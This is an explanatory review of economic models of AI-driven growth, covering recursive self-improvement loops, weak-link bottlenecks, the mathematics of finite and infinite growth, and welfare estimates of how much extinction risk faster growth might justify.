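The four-sector condition leaves out some feedback loops. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* extends the model to include the computing power and data that companies use to train AI. If more capable AI raises output, the extra output can pay for larger training runs and generate more data, and both make the next AI more capable. This loop could accelerate growth even if nobody found a better algorithm.

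The feedback loop can also occur within a single AI company rather than the whole economy. Output in the economic model then means the company's revenue, and the company spends what it earns from one AI model on chips and data for the next. According to the paper, this is self-evidently already happening.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) makes the automation share part of a loop, whereas Davidson and colleagues' thresholds take the automation shares as given. In the paper's model, the accumulation of data and capital allows machines to take over more tasks. Machines may be poor substitutes for people at any given moment, but the range of tasks they can do keeps expanding until they dominate production. Output can then become infinite in finite time.

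More loops do not help if the connections between them are weak. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that AI might become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. In the four-sector condition, f_S would then be high while the other automation shares stayed low. With r_S at about 1, that would leave the economy close to the threshold, and AI could improve rapidly by its own measures while output grew much as before.

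The same paper estimates how strong the research loop is today. It measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and leaves out the economic loops because they are slower. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the paper estimates that the gain per point has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and test software on their own. It concludes that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but appears to be getting stronger.

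## Tasks that machines do slowly or not at all

The thresholds for explosive growth in several sectors depend on the assumption that a shortage of one task never limits progress on the others. Many economists reject that assumption. In their models, returns to machine intelligence diminish because other inputs stay scarce, especially work that only people can do.

### Weak links

Suppose an economy consists of many equally important tasks, people initially do all of them, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3. Machines then learn to do some of the tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost. The table shows output as a multiple of its initial level.

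| Share of tasks that machines do without limit | Displaced workers stay idle | Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 |
| 100% | Infinite | Infinite |

If people still do a fraction h of the tasks, output is (1/h)^(σ/(1−σ)) when displaced workers stay idle and (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)) when they move to the tasks people still do. Both are finite as long as h is above zero.

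Increasing returns in AI research do not remove this limit. In the software loop with r = 1.2, efficiency becomes infinite after about 15 years. But if people still do a tenth of all tasks then, output is at most 27 times its initial level. After that, it can grow only as fast as people improve at their tasks or machines take over more of them. For output to become infinite, the share of tasks people do has to reach zero or shrink towards it fast enough.

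Economists call the scarce tasks weak links or bottlenecks. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 is a standard example: a rubber seal failed, although thousands of other parts worked. In "A.I. and Our Economic Future", Jones applies the idea to computers. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

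US growth stayed at about 2% as computing became much cheaper after 1970. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that someone who had foreseen that fall in price might have expected most workers to be obsolete by now. The steady growth is good evidence about machines that get faster at a limited set of tasks, but weaker evidence about machines that also learn to choose the hypothesis.

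Jones concludes that growth will accelerate substantially only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Harm from AI could come sooner, because the failure of one link can be enough to make the whole system fail. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could help someone attack the financial system or a virology lab, long before AI does enough other work to speed up growth.

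### Unlimited software, unlimited thinking

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much AI would add to today's output if it could do some of the work without limit. Software accounts for about 2% of US output. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, an infinite supply of software would raise output by less than 1%.

They then consider all the cognitive work that people do, which they take to be a third of the economy. They estimate the gain from unlimited machine labour on those tasks at 18%. The gain depends heavily on σ. It is 50% if σ is 0.5, nearly 240% if σ is 0.75, and infinite if σ is 1.

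These figures exclude any new work that displaced workers might do. Half of all labour income goes to cognitive work in this example, so a large part of the workforce would be free to do something else. If displaced workers doubled the labour available for the remaining human tasks, and were as good at them as existing workers, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48%, which is still modest given an unlimited supply of cognitive work.

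Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 because most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7. In their model, that elasticity is an upper bound on σ, since firms can also respond to cheap machines by automating more tasks. They also point out that the number of transistors on a chip has grown about 50 million-fold since the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If computers could easily replace other inputs, falling computer prices should have raised that share.

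### Automation in the United States since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also tried to measure how much automation has contributed to growth. In their model, either machines or people can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A firm automates a task when the two costs are equal, so the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people. Productivity growth is therefore

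baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' lead

Machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks each year than people do at theirs. Baseline growth covers improvements in people's own abilities and everything else. Productivity in US private business grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. Baseline growth contributed about −0.1 percentage points, and the rest came from capital's 35% share multiplied by machines' lead of 3.6 percentage points.

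To calculate the lead, Jones and Tonetti needed to know when machines took over each task. No such record exists, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to compile one. It listed essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle do, then estimated how far each was automated, decade by decade. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

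They then asked how much productivity growth the country would have lost if machines had kept improving but had never taken over another task.

| Sector and starting year | Remaining human tasks automated each year | Machines' lead (percentage points a year) | Productivity growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950 | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture, 1950 | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers, 1987 | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
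| Motor vehicles, 1987 | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade, 1987 | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software, 1987 | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

The 87% loss is a case of diminishing returns to better machines. If machines improve only at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks become so cheap that further improvement adds almost nothing to total output. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, compared with an actual 42%, if machines had not taken on new tasks. Growth continued because they did.

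The exact percentage depends heavily on σ. The loss is 57% with σ at 0.1 and 134% with σ at 0.5. The higher figure would mean that productivity fell despite 73 years of better machines, which is hard to believe. The dates from ChatGPT matter even more. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, their lead in private business would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the method could attribute only about 3% of productivity growth after 1950 to automation. In a disclaimer in the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results.

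### Two simulations of the future

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a constant share of output on finding new ideas, which improve machines a lot and people a little. As machines improve, firms automate more tasks in both production and research. Ideas get harder to find, with returns to research (r) of one third.

In the first simulation, machines everywhere keep improving at the pace they have in private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration.

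In the second scenario, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines' lead is 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Both simulations start in 2020, and US growth did not jump to 4.2% that year, so the singularity date in the second simulation is best read as a delay of about 40 years after all machines start improving like computers. Under the feedback equation, an economy with the same initial growth and the same strength of feedback would reach the singularity in about 23 years. Jones and Tonetti attribute the slower explosion to weak links.

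Each simulation was run with three assumptions about the last tasks: machines eventually do everything, people keep about 3% of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the first simulation, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so the choice of assumption hardly affects anyone alive today. After that, growth explodes if machines do everything. If people keep 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve.

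### How fast automation must advance

Fast enough automation can offset bottlenecks, as Davidson and colleagues found, and Jones and Tonetti's model gives an idea of the speed required. When the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth is explosive if, approximately,

ℓ + x/(1−σ) > g

Here ℓ is how fast people improve at their tasks, x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the initial growth rate of total output. Output pays for research, so research spending also grows at rate g. The left-hand side is the growth in income per person that comes from the ideas this research produces. If it is larger than g, the loop produces faster growth than it started with.

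Automating a share of the remaining human tasks raises output per worker by a larger percentage than that share, because workers concentrate on fewer tasks. At σ = 0.3, automating 1% of these tasks raises output per worker by about 1.4%. The gain is smaller when σ is lower, so automation has to be faster to compensate, as in Tadepalli's capability condition for AI research.

With ℓ at 0.5% and g at 3%, the threshold for x is 1.75% a year. The first simulation uses the historical pace of 1.7%, and the second uses about 4%. The historical pace is just below the threshold, but the gap is far smaller than the likely error in ChatGPT's dates. Growth in the first simulation would still eventually reach 19% a year, after a very long transition.

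Since the historical pace is so close to the threshold, it is no surprise that the results have changed between versions.

| Version | Productivity growth lost without automation after 1950 | Gain in income by 2060 if history continues | Growth in 2040 if all machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Essentially all | 19% | – |
| March 2026 | 87% | 13% | Nearly 10% |
| Slides, May 2026 | – | 15% | 13% |

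The January version put the economy above the threshold for explosive growth. A summary of a February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), gives automation's share of past growth as "around half". In every version, growth picks up slowly at first in the scenario that continues historical patterns, and income is only 3% or 4% above its old trend by 2040.

### Physical work as the bottleneck

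Jones and Tonetti treat all tasks alike, whether cognitive or physical. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which includes all work a person could do remotely, and a physical sector, which includes all work that requires a person or machine on site. Surgery and classroom teaching therefore belong to the physical sector, however much thought they take.

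In the model, AI can easily replace people within the intelligence sector, and the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors is 0.6. Nobody has measured this elasticity directly, so Kording and Marinescu borrowed an estimate for capital and labour in US manufacturing.

With an elasticity below 1, output approaches a ceiling as AI becomes plentiful, a result called intelligence saturation. A better controller can help a car factory waste less steel, but the factory still needs steel to make cars. In the model's baseline economy, once AI does all the intelligence tasks, an infinite amount of further AI would raise output only about 3.2-fold. Adding unlimited physical machines would raise the ceiling about another fivefold, but output would still be limited because physical work in the model also needs people.

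Kording and Marinescu treat physical inputs as almost stationary because robots have improved much more slowly than AI. The average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, after inflation. Its price therefore halved about every 13 years, and the decline is slowing, whereas the price of AI for a given task has been halving about every six months. If robots became good substitutes for physical workers and multiplied as quickly as AI, the physical and intelligence sectors could grow together and intelligence would not saturate. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that progress in robotics could make physical labour far easier to replace, but they do not simulate that case.

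The ceiling also disappears if the products of the two sectors are good substitutes, for example if online lessons can replace classrooms. Output then keeps rising as AI accumulates, even with a fixed amount of physical work.

#### Wages that rise and then fall

In this model, automation makes intelligence cheap, which raises the value of physical workers, but it also pushes wages down as people who lose intelligence jobs crowd into physical ones. In the baseline, wages rise as long as automation increases output by a larger percentage than it increases the share of workers in physical jobs. If output rises by 10% and that share by 5%, wages rise by about 8%.

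At first the gain in output outweighs the effect of crowding, but later crowding dominates and wages fall. This happens when the stocks of AI and physical machines are fixed, which is most realistic if automation is sudden. Kording and Marinescu also simulate cases in which AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years while the stock of AI keeps growing.

| AI doubles every | Elasticity between sectors | Wages during automation | Wages afterwards |
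|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.6 | Rise quickly | Level off |
| 24 months | 0.6 | Rise more slowly | Keep rising, then level off |
| 24 months | 1.33 | Rise, then fall | Rise without limit |

Good substitutes therefore hurt workers during the transition but help them in the long run. When online lessons can replace classrooms, teachers lose bargaining power while automation is under way, but a shortage of classrooms does not later stop incomes from growing.

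The baseline path shows what could happen and is not a forecast. Kording and Marinescu chose two of its parameters to produce wages that rise and then fall. If the physical sector has a weight of 0.35 in output instead of 0.2, wages rise throughout. Doubling the stock of physical machines makes wages rise further before they fall, so Kording and Marinescu suggest encouraging investment in physical capital, and perhaps slowing automation while that investment takes place.

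Similarly, automating part of a job can make the rest of it more valuable. In a 2026 talk, Jones recalled that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that we should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, whereas a self-driving car takes over a driver's whole job, so Jones expects drivers to do worse.

### Objections to the slow forecasts

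Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that nothing about Jones and Tonetti's model is particularly "AI", and that a growth economist would have recognized its parts ten years ago. Coey was writing about the January version, but the March version has the same structure.

One of Coey's objections is that research in the model improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. In reality, companies have strong incentives to work on the bottlenecks. Jones's own account supports this, since weak links in it are scarce and therefore earn high returns. Directed research would speed up the automation of the last tasks, where progress in the model is slowest. It would help less if people still do those tasks because they are hard to automate rather than because nobody has tried.

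Coey also points out that the model has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves AI faster than it improves anything else. Adding a separate AI sector would let machine intelligence grow much faster, but weak links would still limit the effect on output unless the better AI also took over new tasks. Scarce computing power for experiments can hold back AI research in the same way.

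Another suggestion is to add digital workers, a stock of AI labour that grows with investment and can do the same tasks as people. Machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task they do well enough, so the new stock would change the forecast mainly if it could take on many tasks at once. Coey objects to how the model treats tools, because better computers in it don't make people more productive at the tasks they still do. If AI helps a negotiator prepare or an electrician find a fault, it strengthens the weak links without replacing anyone. Jones and Tonetti could reply that the preparation is a separate, automated subtask. Their instructions to ChatGPT do split partly automated tasks this way, but it is hard to say how much of the effect that captures.

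Coey concedes that extensions are far easier to suggest than to build, and offers no alternative forecast. On the blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. McCluskey largely accepts the model but expects AI and robots to match people at general-purpose work by about 2030. Any weak links left after that, such as energy, would mostly not involve human labour, so it would no longer matter how much a shortage of people limits output.

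In Jones and Tonetti's equations, with σ at 0.3, growth of 30% a year would require machines to take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, roughly 12 times the historical rate. At that pace, the human share of tasks would fall from 19% to about 1% in 15 years.

McCluskey argues for a break in the old trend because AI systems began to transfer what they learn from one task to another about a decade ago. The data in the paper end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. That is a fair criticism of any forecast that extends the old trend. But McCluskey's own evidence, such as METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long tasks, is mostly about cognitive work, so the weakest step in the argument is the claim that physical work will follow the same pattern.

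Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that economic growth depends on. Jones offers the self-driving car as a counterexample, since it is still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US defence research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles. But engineers developed most of those cars before general-purpose AI existed, so they may be a poor guide to how long the next machines will take.

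## Growth without diminishing returns: infinity, ceilings and welfare

If machines take over the remaining tasks and the combined feedback loops outweigh diminishing returns, the feedback equation, dy/dt = k·y^p with p above 1, gives infinite output at a finite date. This result depends on two simplifications, that growth is tied to a power of the current level and that every improvement speeds up the next one immediately. Without these simplifications, growth can keep accelerating and still be finite at every date.

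### Accelerating growth that stays finite

Ord starts from a more general equation, dA/dt = f(A), where A measures the ability of AI and f can be any function. A small gain dA then takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up these times from the starting level, A₀, gives the time needed to reach infinity:

T = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the integral is finite, A has a singularity at that time. If it is infinite, A never gets there, however fast it grows.

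With f(A) = k·A^p and p above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, so the total is finite. Ord's counterexample is

dA/dt = k·A·log A

Here the growth rate is k·log A, which rises without limit, but doubling times shrink too slowly for A to become infinite in finite time. Starting from A = 2, they shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of that series eventually exceeds any number.

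The result is a double exponential, in which the number of doublings grows exponentially. If k is 0.069, A is squared every ten years. The table compares this path with one that has p = 1.5 and the same starting level and growth rate.

| Year | dA/dt proportional to A·log A | dA/dt proportional to A^1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 (4.8%) | 2 (4.8%) |
| 20 | 16 (19%) | 7.4 (9%) |
| 40 | 65,536 (77%) | 1,300 (123%) |
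| 50 | 4.3 billion (154%) | Infinite since year 42 |

The path without a singularity is ahead until shortly before the other one becomes infinite, so rising growth rates are not a sign that a singularity is coming. In another of Ord's examples, AI improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, growth would be super-exponential, but AI would never become infinitely capable.

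Growth could follow A·log A if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive by learning from a growing number of others. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But Ord concedes that it holds only in a narrow range of cases. Squaring log A brings back the singularity, while duplicated effort or ideas becoming harder to find could stop growth from accelerating. The fact that improvements take time is a much stronger reason to expect growth to stay finite.

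### The time one round takes

AI developers have to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

If every round takes at least some minimum time, a singularity is impossible, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose a lab needs three months per round, and each system's efficiency is the square of the previous one's. Starting from 2, efficiency grows extremely fast but stays finite, reaching 65,536 after one year and about 10^77 after two.

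Ord proves that a singularity requires the durations of all the rounds to add up to a finite time and the gains to add up to infinity. If the rounds last 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, the total time is infinite, and no gain per round, however large, can produce a singularity. If the nth round instead lasts 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, the total is about 101 years. A would then become infinite even if the gains shrank as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

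In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which the rounds shorten quickly enough. AI does the research that doubles the speed of computer chips. The new chips run the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, chips are 1,024 times as fast and 34 hours remain. The next doubling must take 17 hours, in which the AI has to design a better chip, a factory has to make it and someone has to install it. The model also assumes that researchers never duplicate work and that ideas never get harder to find (λ = 1 and β = 0 in the research equation).

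If a new generation of chips always takes at least three months, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and three months, and every later one takes three months. Chips are 16 times as fast after 3.75 years, and from then on their speed grows 16-fold every year, which is very fast exponential growth but not a singularity.

Ord considers such a minimum very likely. Some feedback loops take decades, such as developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology. Developing better training methods takes months. An AI can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but that software is a small part of the system, and the gains would probably run out quickly if the model stayed the same.

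Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, add a delay to the research equation, so that a new AI system contributes to research only after a fixed time. Any delay, however short, rules out a singularity, but growth is still a double exponential if r is above 1. If r is about 1.39 and the delay is three months, the number of doublings eventually doubles every 6.4 months. Once growth follows this pattern, an AI 1,000 times as efficient as at the start becomes a million times as efficient about six months later, and a trillion times about six months after that. The proof does not cover systems in which some improvements also feed back instantly.

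### Slowing down and stopping

Diminishing returns, as modellers usually specify them, slow progress but never stop it. In the research equation, each doubling of technology makes the next one harder by the same factor, so technology eventually passes any given level. A ceiling, by contrast, stops progress at a particular level, even if returns were increasing until then.

The table extends the earlier example of automated software research, in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

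| | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.7 (r = 0.86) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to become 1,000 times as efficient | 7.5 years | 14 years |
| Time to become a trillion times as efficient | 14 years | 209 years |
| Final level if the ceiling is 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Returns to research determine how soon progress reaches the ceiling and, if the ceiling is high, whether it does so within the lifetime of anyone alive today.

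Ord lists several possible ceilings, and an intelligence explosion would stop at the lowest one that researchers could not raise.

| Ceiling | Why progress might stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments, can lose an unfair game and cannot predict chaotic systems |
| Available resources | The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it is slow |
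| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits |
| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may be far below what the same computing power allows |
| Training data | Data leave out much of what people know, especially what they cannot put into words |
| The starting system | Flaws in the first AI could stall progress before any other limit matters |

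Ord lists several reasons why an intelligence explosion might end well before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, and why two explosions might end at different levels. People who discuss intelligence explosions often assume that one would end only at those limits, and so imagine the result as almost all-knowing.

A limit on how fast AI can improve has a different effect from a limit on how capable it can become. If AI can improve by at most a fixed amount each year, its progress approaches a straight line, and if the limit is a fixed percentage, its progress approaches an exponential. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses the same integral test as Ord to find when limits on power, cooling and memory are enough to rule out a singularity. Growth could still be very fast without a singularity.

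### How GATE limits growth

*GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI and the world economy by the research group Epoch AI, combines diminishing returns with ceilings. In the model, investment buys computing power and research, which allow AI to perform more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more investment.

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of hardware and of software | A maximum for each, which the user can change |
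| Usable computing power | 2 × 10^38 operations a year |
| Share of tasks that AI can perform | 100% |
| Land and natural resources | Fixed, if the user includes them |

Software efficiency follows Jones's research equation, except that the model also multiplies the growth rate by the fraction of possible doublings that remain. If software can improve at most a million-fold, then after a thousand-fold improvement it grows half as fast as diminishing returns alone would allow. Efficiency approaches the maximum but never reaches it.

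The limit on computing power comes from heat. It is the output of the most efficient chips that current technology could in theory produce, running on 1% of the solar energy that the Earth receives. That equals the output of nearly 7 quadrillion H100s, the leading AI chip when Epoch AI published the model. A stock of 10 million H100s that doubled every year would pass this limit in about 29 years.

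Other assumptions limit the speed of growth. The cost of adding computing power rises more than quadratically with the pace of expansion, partly because a chip factory takes around two years to build. About 30% of hardware also wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

Together these limits rule out infinite output before the simulation starts. *GATE* can therefore show how growth might approach its ceilings under different assumptions but is not evidence about where the real ceilings are.

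### Reading a singularity as the end of the model

Ord combines a minimum generation time with a ceiling to describe how an explosion might unfold.

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter, so the growth rate climbs. Growth is super-exponential in this phase.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
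4. AI approaches a ceiling, and progress levels off.

An equation with a singularity might fit the second phase well and then fail. The same is true of exponential growth, which describes bacteria in a dish accurately until they begin to run out of food. Physicists often read a singularity in a model as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before that point, and Ord suggests treating an infinite level of AI in the same way. (For a few measures, infinity is harmless: the average time between a system's failures becomes infinite once it stops making mistakes.)

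World population shows how such an equation can fail. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted two thousand years of population data with a curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. A month before that date, Li and colleagues noted that world population was still finite. The curve did, however, describe a long period of accelerating population growth fairly well.

The date of a singularity is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on how long the model's acceleration could last. What happens afterwards depends on what stops it. Growth might settle at ten times its old pace, in which case AI would make a decade of progress every year. Ord warns that this could be dangerously fast, even if growth never became super-exponential.

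### How chance affects the date

The research equation gives a single date for a singularity because it treats progress as smooth. Li and colleagues instead model progress as separate improvements that arrive at random times, and more often as AI gets better. A singularity is still certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but its date now depends on chance, especially if progress comes in a few large steps.

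In their illustration, r is about 1.39 and efficiency initially doubles about every 4.5 months. Smooth progress would then reach the singularity after 16.7 months.

| Each improvement multiplies efficiency by | Average time to singularity | 90% range | Chance within a year | Average time left when the acceleration is detectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 | Almost zero | 10 months |
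| 1.1 | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% | 5.6 months |
| 2 | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 | 14% | 1.7 months |
| 10 | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 | 20% | 0.3 months |

The last column shows how much time remains once an observer can distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth with a 5% error rate. The observer needs to see 130 improvements if each is 1%, but they arrive quickly and most of the time is still ahead. When each improvement doubles efficiency, nine are enough, but the explosion is nearly over by then. This observer sees every improvement as it arrives and knows in advance what the acceleration would look like. Someone following real AI progress would have to rely on product releases and partial records, though they might also have information that the model leaves out.

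Forecasts also do not become relatively more precise as the singularity approaches. When each improvement doubles efficiency, the expected time left is always about 4.2 times the current average doubling time, and the 90% range runs from 2.1 to 7.1 times. A government that needed a year to prepare would have to start while doublings took at least 5.6 months to be 95% sure of finishing in time. In this illustration they take 4.5 months at the outset, so the government could not be that sure even if it started immediately.

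Uncertainty about r adds much more. Li and colleagues take a published range for r of 0.73 to 2.09 and find a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to a singularity under smooth progress is 17 months, with a 7% chance of more than ten years. They stress that none of these numbers is a forecast.

### What infinite consumption would be worth

If growth accelerated without limit, the benefits might seem to justify almost any risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) tests this by asking how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth.

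The answer depends mainly on ζ, the measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value. Suppose that ζ is 2, and count consumption, c, in multiples of today's US average. A person's well-being in a year is then

u = ū − 1/c

Death counts as zero, and ū is a constant. As consumption c grows without limit, 1/c approaches zero and well-being approaches ū but never exceeds it.

To find ū, Jones uses the common US estimate that a life is worth about $10 million. This makes a year of life worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average yearly consumption. For this to hold at c = 1, ū must be 7. The average American therefore has a well-being of 6 out of a possible 7, and infinite consumption would raise it by only a sixth. If the alternative were to stay at today's level of consumption forever, the largest acceptable risk of extinction would be one in seven, or about 14%.

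But consumption would also grow without advanced AI. Jones assumes that it would grow by 2% a year, and discounts future well-being by 2% a year, which includes a 1% yearly chance of dying. Total welfare per person is then

- **with infinite consumption:** 7/0.02 = 350
- **without advanced AI:** 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325

The term 1/0.04 is the total discounted shortfall from the maximum. The annual shortfall starts at 1 and shrinks by 2% a year as people get richer, and the discount rate reduces its weight by another 2% a year. Infinite consumption would justify an extinction risk of at most 1 − 325/350, or about 7%.

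The table gives the largest acceptable risk for other values of ζ, and for an AI that also halves the death rate.

| ζ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When ζ is 2 or 3, infinite consumption is worth only slightly more than growth of 10% a year, so whether growth reaches a singularity or stays finite makes little difference to welfare. When ζ is 1 or less, well-being has no upper limit, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values above 1.

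In a simpler version of the model, the best choice depends sharply on ζ. Each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of extinction. With ζ = 1, the best plan is to continue for 40 years, which makes people 55 times as rich and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With ζ = 2, the best plan is to stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the best plan in both cases is not to start.

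Poorer people would reasonably accept more risk, because extra consumption is worth more to them. With ζ = 2, someone who consumes half the US average should accept a risk of up to 14% for infinite consumption, twice the limit for the average American.

#### If AI also extends lives

Longer lives change the result because extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does. If AI cuts the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years. The discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, and total welfare with infinite consumption rises from 350 to 7/0.015, or about 467. The largest acceptable risk is then 1 − 325/467, or 30%. Nearly all of the increase comes from longer lives, so it hardly matters whether consumption becomes infinite or grows by 10% a year.

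Giving the future more weight strengthens the contrast. With a discount rate of 0.55% instead of 2% and ζ = 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption alone falls from 7% to 3%, because the future that extinction would destroy counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. Part of this increase comes from a larger population, since the model holds the birth rate constant while fewer people die. But the effect does not depend on that assumption. In another of Jones's examples, the number of births each year is fixed and future welfare is not discounted, and doubling everyone's lifespan still justifies a risk of up to 50%.

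These calculations treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people consider extinction worse than that, which would lower the acceptable risk. The calculations also assume a choice between using AI now and never using it. If research could make AI safer, waiting might be better, even when the present risk is below the acceptable level.

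Diminishing returns to consumption also make safety worth paying for, because rich people lose little by consuming less. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per person. Spread over 20 years, that would be at least 5% of output a year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

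## Measuring the returns to machine intelligence

Whether automated research would speed up or fade depends largely on r, the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If AI did all software research on fixed hardware, progress would accelerate with r above 1. In the condition for accelerating growth across several sectors, r determines how much each kind of research adds to the total feedback. Researchers have estimated r for fields ranging from chess programs to the whole US economy, with central estimates from about 0.3 to 7.

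### Comparing two growth rates

In the research equation, technology grows at a yearly rate of δ·L^λ·A^(−β). If that rate has been steady, the gain from adding researchers must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With g_A for the growth rate of technology and g_L for the growth rate of research input, this means

λ·g_L = β·g_A, so r = λ/β = g_A/g_L

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of what research achieves by the growth rate of research input. Eth and Davidson make a rough estimate this way in Forethought's report on software intelligence explosions. The median class of computer algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year between 1970 and 2014. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. Eth and Davidson put little trust in this number,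 and most programmers do not work on improving algorithms.

Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors used the same kind of ratio in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the best-known study of the subject. They estimated a β of 3.1 for the US economy as a whole and 0.2 for computer chips. Both estimates assume that λ is 1, so r is 1/β, or 0.32 for the economy and 5 for chips. Each time chip performance doubles, the next improvement of the same percentage takes only 15% more research, a far smaller increase than in the whole economy. Davidson's own estimates for computing hardware are similar, at about 7 over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though both may be somewhat too high.

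### Chess, vision and language models

A ratio of two averages leaves out variation over time, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) show in *Estimating Idea Production* using Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured how much less computation newer versions needed to play as well as older ones. Efficiency rose with small fluctuations between 2013 and 2024, apart from a large jump in 2020, when the developers added neural networks. Erdil and his co-authors therefore fit models in which progress has a steady trend, random fluctuations and occasional jumps. Where data are scarce, they combine the data with prior assumptions about plausible parameter values.

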